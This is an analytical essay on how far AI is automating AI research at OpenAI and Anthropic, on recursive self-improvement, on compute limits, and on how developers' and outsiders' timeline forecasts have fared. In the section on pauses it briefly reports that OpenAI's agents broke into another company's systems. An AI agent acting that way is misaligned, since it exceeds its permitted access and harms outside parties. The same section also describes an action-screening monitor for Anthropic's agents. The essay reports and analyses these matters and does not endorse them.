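OpenAI's best-known evidence is that its agents work 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. It compared the total running time of its agents with the total working time of its research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total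 as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though people still had to step in during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI has probably met the goal as it defined it, because the definition allows for interventions ("under human direction") and sets no minimum success rate. But OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements and did the grading, and the intervention rate it describes is for tasks shorter than the "few days" in the definition. By Naam's reading of OpenAI's data, agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, which also suggests that the intern is unreliable. Showing that it can usually finish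 three days' work would take better evidence.

Other signs suggest the agents are useful. Attendance at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

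### How much research does Claude lead?

Anthropic published a different kind of measurement on 17 September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated AI's role in its research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

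By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where Claude would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time.

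The index records who does the work, which is only loosely related to how fast the work gets done. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the connection. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or lower, because supervision takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) notes that Anthropic's bottleneck in human code review is a real example of Amdahl's law.

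Anthropic has also estimated the speed-up directly. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, it wrote that the gain from AI was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. It found that AI helped mostly with carrying out engineering and less with research judgement. Kwa notes that the company has not published its method.

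METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, but kept both criticisms. The second objection matters for forecast dates because research can speed up a great deal while the index still shows nothing at AL5.

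### From faster researchers to faster research

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and at OpenAI, agents run for longer than people work. But Anthropic reported no doubling of its pace. These findings are compatible because research also needs compute. A researcher who can write ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for chips to run them on.

Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who also graded Amodei's coding forecast:

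research pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one gets done. Kwa's simplest estimate is that eight times as much code makes a researcher 2.83 times as productive. If compute stays the same, research would then go 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

| Estimate | Researcher's output | Pace of research with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
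| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.66 times |
| Eight times the code, taken at face value | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
| Needed for a doubling of pace | 3.52 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.14 times |

Anthropic employees' estimates of their own gains from AI imply that the company had already more than doubled its research speed when it reported being well short of doubling it. The employees probably overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

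The exponents are as uncertain as the inputs. If labour's exponent were 0.7, an output of 2.83 would be enough to double the pace, but if it were 0.4, the same output would raise the pace only 1.5 times. Researchers have used companies' spending to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, but the results are inconclusive. Randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips would be a better test, but it would be expensive.

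Anthropic's threshold also leaves out growth in compute. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by the formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.52 times as productive, total effort would rise about fivefold, but Anthropic could still say that AI had only just doubled its pace.

METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed need not conflict with the Mythos Preview card, because models improved in the seven months between the two. METR's range is also wide enough to include every row of the table.

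### Does the loop sustain itself?

AI research that speeds up can slow down again, because each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI would help enough to keep research accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips.

Their argument follows a small improvement around a loop. Suppose researchers make training 1% more efficient, so that they need 1% less compute for the same result. The next model is then slightly more capable. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, tenfold efficiency is worth about 15 points, so 1% is worth about 0.065 points. The better model makes research slightly more productive, which leads to further gains in efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if those gains come to more than the original 1%:

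return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Each index point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15%. They point out that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

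They then compared this threshold with past gains. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as staff report, each point has raised productivity by 9%. Applying Greenblatt's exponent for labour reduces the gain to about 5% a point. By this reckoning, AI progress does speed up further AI progress, but each round adds less than the one before.

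Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon has lagged behind the benchmark trend. This is also evidence against a runaway acceleration, which should have put the time horizon well ahead of the trend.

Neither argument rules out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. The 9% gain per point is an average over 16 points, and the gain has probably risen over time. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last ten points, each of those points would have added 15%, which is the threshold.

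The threshold depends on a disputed estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold annual growth for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% implied by Anthropic's survey. But effort has probably also grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in more effort for the same progress, the return on that effort is lower and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and ask companies to publish the spending figures that would improve it.

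*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die out if it is below 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. So neither a steep trend in METR's horizons nor a steady one can establish whether the loop sustains itself.

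A loop that falls short still brings dates forward by a limited amount. If AI multiplies research effort by 1.77 and then stops improving, a return of 1 means that efficiency eventually settles at 1.77 times what it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of about six months. To move a milestone from 2030 to 2028, AI's help would have to keep growing, or companies would have to find the extra progress elsewhere.

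The loop could also improve some skills faster than others. Research on making models more efficient gives quick, clear results, much like programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think progress in the near term is more likely to speed up in such tasks than across the economy. An automated coder could then arrive early without bringing Amodei's powerful AI much closer, because powerful AI needs expertise in messier fields.

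### Chips, electricity and money

Compute is the most important physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, so more productive researchers will want more chips.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The compute used to train leading models has grown faster, four- to five-fold a year since 2010, but it can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. By Greenblatt's formula, if a company's compute had been tripling every year and then stopped growing, its researchers would have to become about 2.5 times as productive each year to make up the difference.

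Rising compute prices could slow AI research before limited supply does. In his newsletter, Clark discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute may become ten or more times as expensive, because AI systems will be able to do work so valuable that their owners bid up the price. At ten times the price, a laboratory with a fixed budget could afford only a tenth as many chips, and its research would go at about a third of its former pace. Companies that already own their chips would be hurt less, and those earning more from the same demand for AI work could cover part of the increase.

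Data centres also need electricity and local consent. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. Developers can move some of these projects elsewhere, so the sum overstates the lost compute, but finding another site and power supply takes time.

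Financing is a less predictable constraint. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and Anthropic's has grown faster, but they still fund much of their spending with investors' money. A fall in investors' confidence could cut their budgets even if the technology were improving as forecast. In the longer run, economic output limits how much they can spend. Spending that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, which the world economy could not support for long unless AI made the economy grow much faster too.

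The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, limits on energy and chips stop the trend, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely. In the second, which the company believes it is in, AI makes organisations far more productive while people still choose the direction, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Physical limits are probably a weaker objection to a forecast for 2027 than to one for 2030, because companies need fewer further rounds of growth to reach the earlier date. But if the forecast relies on research getting faster and faster, companies would go through those rounds sooner.

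### Research steps that resist automation

OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to pursue to communicating results. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what they produced. By Amdahl's law, a step that AI does little of can limit how much the whole process speeds up. If AI instantly did the tasks that take up 90% of a researcher's working time, the researcher could work at most ten times faster, or about five times faster if those tasks took up 80%.

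Models are improving at some of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's choices about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also note that leading models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom succeed at complex debugging. Deciding which investigation is worth a year's work is also harder than choosing the next step in one.

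Progress can stall even where AI is very capable. The paper gives the example of a training process with two parts that each use half the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one part, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Some parts can also improve only so much. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for instance, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth, in which AI exhausts one kind of improvement before it learns to help with another. A forecaster who extrapolates from a spurt will predict a date that is too early.

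Some skills may need experience that a data centre can't supply. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. If so, an automated researcher would not quickly produce an AI that is good at everything. The argument is stronger for running a company or a hospital than for programming, where a model can practise on software it writes itself. The mathematical results of 2026 also show that models can get far without contact with the real world. The argument therefore counts mainly against early forecasts of the broadest milestones, including Musk's and Amodei's.

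### What the pauses did to the dates

OpenAI stopped some of its research in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. On 20 July it shut down the service on which it trained its agents, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Even a two-week halt to all its research would have directly delayed the March 2028 target by only two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in any forecast.

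The real delay was probably shorter, because researchers moved to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model further after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that chips allocated to models of that class fell by about 59% the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by about 17%. The other models had a much larger allocation to begin with, so the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

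A pause can still delay progress even if a company moves its chips to experiments on weaker models. Those experiments may teach researchers less about the next leading model, and the new restrictions stay in place after the pause ends. But the company keeps receiving chips and collecting ideas during the pause, so it can recover some of the lost time. The permanent checks may slow work only slightly. According to Mint, a monitor screens every action by Anthropic's agents before they carry it out, usually within seconds, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000.

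A long, coordinated slowdown would matter much more. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for a year would remove three doublings from a forecast. If only one company stopped, it would reach its own target later, but a rival could still reach the milestone on time. Holding back a finished model delays public access to it, but the company already has the capability.

Support for slowing down grew in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company published its progress. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for both regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, while Altman argued that companies could pace themselves. President Trump rejected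 new rules. Clark reports that about 1,300 employees, including senior staff from the major Western laboratories, have since asked the US government to help pace progress. This disagreement over who should act makes a long, coordinated pause hard to count on, though another serious incident could change that.

### What is feasible and what will happen

A forecaster can mean that a company could build a system by a certain date if it worked at full speed, or that someone will have built it by then. The first claim can be right even if the system isn't built by that date, because pauses, regulation, cancelled data centres or investors changing their minds could prevent it. The second claim has to take those possibilities into account.

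The AI Futures Project says its November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. Among the developers, Clark comes closest to being this explicit. He gave a 60% chance of a system powerful enough to build its own successor, whether or not a company lets it do so, but he did not say whether that estimate allows for a slowdown before such a system exists.

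Amodei's June forecast depends on scaling laws continuing to hold. This technical condition doesn't cover whether companies will choose to keep scaling. OpenAI has a target for March 2028 but promises to slow or stop if it can't make its systems safe, so the target assumes that safety work keeps up. The company also writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, so its date is best read as a plan that depends on nothing forcing it to stop.

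Musk and Hassabis attach no such condition to their dates in press reports, and neither did Anthropic to the dates it gave the White House in March 2025. Readers will naturally take these dates as forecasts of what will happen. If the speakers meant only when something will be technically feasible, the dates are too early for that use, even if the speakers are right about the technology.

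## How have developers' forecasts turned out, compared with outsiders'?

It is too early to check forecasts for 2028, but enough earlier forecasts have reached their target dates to compare developers' record with outsiders'. The comparison is uneven because outsiders mostly gave probabilities or numbers and developers mostly did not.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and what happened. For a yes-or-no question,

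Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Treated as a yes-or-no question, that is a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Lower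 scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But one bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 cases. Researchers therefore average the scores over many questions.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

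Most executives' statements can't be scored this way. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, but gave no probability. If powerful AI does not arrive by then, Anthropic's score is 0.30 if "expect" meant 55%, and 0.90 if it meant 95%. The company also hasn't agreed with anyone on what would count as powerful AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets its own test and gives the forecast a probability of about 6%. Its author will score 0.004 if the forecast fails and 0.88 if it comes true. He gives Anthropic some credit for making a forecast, but wishes the company had also said what it expected to happen before then.

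### Forecasts that have fallen due

Without probabilities, the best available check is to compare each speaker's words with what happened. Several websites now do this, including AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The table below includes some of its cases and others it does not list among its settled forecasts.

| Speaker | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
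| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training as radiologists | 2021 | Missed as a forecast about jobs |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | A detailed account of how AI would develop over five years | 2026 | Mostly right |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Came true |
| Amodei, August 2023 | Human-level AI of some kind in two to three years | August 2025 to August 2026 | Disputed |
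| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Probably missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed; four to 12 months late at Anthropic |
| Altman, October 2025 | An intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
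| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met, and far exceeded in mathematics |

Some of these results depend on what the speaker meant. Marcus writes in *There are no heroes in commercial AI* that Amodei, on a podcast in August 2023, forecast AGI within two to three years. In that interview, with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described something narrower, a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. By August 2026 the leading models arguably met that description, though they did not meet the usual definition of AGI.

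AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's forecast about agents as a miss. But he wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, so strictly he couldn't have been wrong. Companies did begin to use coding agents widely that year. Whether those agents "joined the workforce" depends on whether the phrase covers tools that an engineer supervises.

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could act as a mid-level engineer. Late that year, the best model METR had tested could finish programming tasks that take a person five hours about half the time. Mid-level engineers are expected to handle projects that last weeks, so the forecast was probably wrong. However, nobody had defined "mid-level" beforehand.

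A forecast can look more accurate in hindsight than it was. The Olympiad medal settled a bet between Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at about 8%. Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but he had not said that AI would win.

OpenAI made the two developer forecasts that clearly succeeded, but neither is impressive. OpenAI itself defined what counted as a research intern and judged whether it had built one. Its forecast of very small discoveries was so modest that its own models fulfilled it within months. Most of the developers' bolder statements in the table failed or led to arguments about what they meant.

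The next forecast to fall due, in January 2027, is Amodei's at Davos about software engineering. As quoted in Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026), it contains both "might" and "may", so he could defend it whatever happens. When reminded at the same event of his earlier forecast of AI at the level of a Nobel laureate by 2026 or 2027, he replied that it was hard to know exactly when something would happen, but that he didn't think it would "turn out to be that far off".

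### How outsiders did

Participants in the same 2022 tournament made similar mistakes when they forecast scores on three AI benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long texts. Averaged over these and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. The same groups were too optimistic about green technology, which suggests that they don't simply expect little change in every field. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

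Across all 38 questions that had come due, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule either. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

The institute has since set up a larger panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Some of these experts work in the AI business, so they are outsiders only in that they don't speak for a leading developer. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

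In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% within months of the survey. But a commenter on the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a small gain in ability can look like years of progress.

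The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons, with less excuse. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. When the survey opened, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. The forecast therefore implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate, even though horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that the median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. If horizons had kept doubling every four months after the March test of Mythos Preview, they would have reached eight hours in about September 2026.

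Other groups did better. In early 2025, 421 followers of the AI Digest newsletter forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had worked in AI for only a few years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that their median forecasts for benchmarks were quite close. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified. They did worse on events that no benchmark measures. They gave OpenAI a 60%, 30% and 65% chance of raising its risk rating in three areas, and it raised all three. These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

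Outsiders' worst forecast was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's, until about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, that estimate was about 28 years too late.

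| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
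| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | Probably September 2026 |

Experts do not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers and judged them "just right" as a whole.

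A careful model can also fail because of a single input. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 AI Digest forecasters, had earlier built an influential model of when AI would transform the world. According to a retrospective quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, her estimate of companies' spending on computing was close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

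The most detailed outside forecast is the scenario *AI 2027*, which its authors graded themselves in early 2026. They found that the measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, were advancing at roughly 65% of the forecast pace, so a year of forecast progress was taking about 18 months. Most of the events they described were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on how they combine the quantities. Counting all 15 predictions equally, seven of which were about compute, gives an average of 75%. When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, it estimated 70–90%, so a forecast year was taking 13 to 17 months.

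The scenario did worst on coding uplift. One of its authors explained in a comment at the newsletter Second Thoughts that the grade was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping to begin with. Their error was more in that starting estimate than in the rate of change they predicted.

### Were company leaders only slightly too fast?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared these groups' forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. He wrote that a reader who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have "done pretty well".

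Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores grow. While scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has just risen from 2% to 4% will soon be rising by much more than two points at a time.

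His rule amounts to multiplying the wait a developer predicts by one to three. It fits Amodei's coding forecast fairly well if only Anthropic's own merged code counts. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and at Anthropic it took 10 to 18. The rule fits less well if he meant the whole world's code, as his words suggest, because nobody has shown that AI's share has reached 90% even now, after 21 months.

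The rule also depends on which statements go into the comparison. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, recalls that Musk promised in 2019 that a million self-driving taxis would be on the road in 2020, and later moved the date to 2026. Even if the taxis had appeared in 2026, the wait would have been seven years, far more than three times the original. A rule for interpreting executives should be tested on those with bad records too, though one could fairly leave this case out because driving is a different problem from writing code and the promise predates Todd's period. Any collection of delays also leaves out forecasts that never come true, since those have no delay to measure.

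Eighteen months is also too short to test the longer forecasts. If we read Amodei's August 2023 statement as a forecast of AGI within three years and allow three times as long, we can't call it wrong until August 2032. So the evidence for Todd's rule comes from promises of a few months to a year, and we can't infer much from it about whether a target three years away will be met in three years or in nine.

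Todd's 18 months were also unusual because they all came after April 2024, when progress sped up, according to Epoch AI's index. Anyone who assumed rapid progress would have looked wise over that period, but a chip shortage or coordinated slowdown in 2025 would have vindicated the cautious forecasters. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI, though, and its three years included time before the speed-up, so Todd's choice of dates doesn't fully explain why outsiders' forecasts were too slow.

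A more basic problem with comparing the groups is that outsiders mostly answered questions about benchmarks and revenue, while executives mostly talked about jobs, code and general intelligence. Mathematics is one of the few subjects on which both made forecasts. OpenAI, like the outsiders, expected progress there to come later than it did, and had put significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came closer with a forecast in July 2025 that Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics.

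Which group is more optimistic also varies. In spring 2026, superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about time horizons. They expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, so their forecast was closer to the trend.

Todd has some stake in the answer, because a finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI vindicates him. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. To his credit, he is open about his mistakes. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and the best model had reached 94% by September. In answer to a question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay institute's problems by the end of 2027. But most of the errors he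 admits to were forecasts that were too cautious, and these support his argument. The main exception is his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

I would still keep part of his conclusion.

### The case that developers are usually wrong

Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. He accuses Altman and Amodei of hinting endlessly that AGI is near, then quietly moving the deadline back when it doesn't arrive. The history of Anthropic's dates for powerful AI gives him some support. Marcus also says he offered Amodei a million-dollar bet against AI becoming smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and that Amodei never replied. A bet would have forced the two to agree on a test. Marcus explains the optimism by saying that executives lose nothing by making promises.

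The public ledgers' results seem to support his view. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts. The four from people at AI companies had all failed, and the other, about the Olympiad medal, had come true.

With so few cases, a couple of defensible changes alter the result. Altman's statement about agents was too hedged to be proved wrong. Hinton's forecast combined a claim about skill, that deep learning would do better than radiologists, with a claim about careers, that people should stop training as radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger tests only whether AI displaced radiologists. Their number rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, which settles the claim about careers but not the one about skill. If we leave out both cases and add OpenAI's two successful forecasts, the developers' record goes from none out of four to two out of four. The ledger also selects what it calls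 "the loudest public predictions", which are more likely to be extreme.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open. In 2016 Zuckerberg said that one of Meta's goals for the next five to ten years was to do better than people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. The archive also lists this as a falsified prediction, although a company can miss a goal without having predicted that it would succeed.

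Predictions that human-level AI is a couple of decades away date back to at least 1965, when Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI in a study published in 2012. They found that people tended to predict it would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. This record is a good reason to distrust a confident tone, but a weaker reason to reject the present forecasts, which mostly look one to three years ahead and rest on measured trends that Simon did not have.

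### Capability and economic effect

Much of this dispute disappears if we separate forecasts that AI will get much better very fast from forecasts that it will transform the world, as Hanania does in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks the first kind has clearly proved right, which makes it more puzzling that the expected growth and job losses haven't appeared.

Todd mostly presents evidence about AI's capabilities, while Marcus's best cases are mostly about work. According to Marcus, for instance, AI could complete only 2.5% of the online jobs in a test called the Remote Labor Index in December 2025. Models have improved since then, but agents were supposed to join the workforce in 2025.

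Altman has conceded that he expected AI to change the economy faster than it has. In a podcast interview in August 2026, he said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He was talking about how fast society adapts, although the headline could be read as an admission about AI itself. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected software businesses to be in trouble very quickly, but they weren't, because people keep buying from the same companies and using the tools they know. In the same interview, he called the technology "incredible".

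Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was wrong in a similar way, underestimating how soon AI would master a skill and overestimating how soon that skill would affect society. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, reports that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected. The wave of AI-written propaganda he also predicted did not appear.

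Outsiders have forecast AI's economic effects better than its capabilities. Most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Even people who follow AI closely can overestimate its social effects. The AI Digest's readers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

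Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because outsiders underestimated it badly. Even *AI 2027* was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But despite its extremely fast growth, the industry is still small enough that the economy could still look much as it did before. The $100 billion rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is about a third of one percent of American economic output, and part of it comes from customers abroad.

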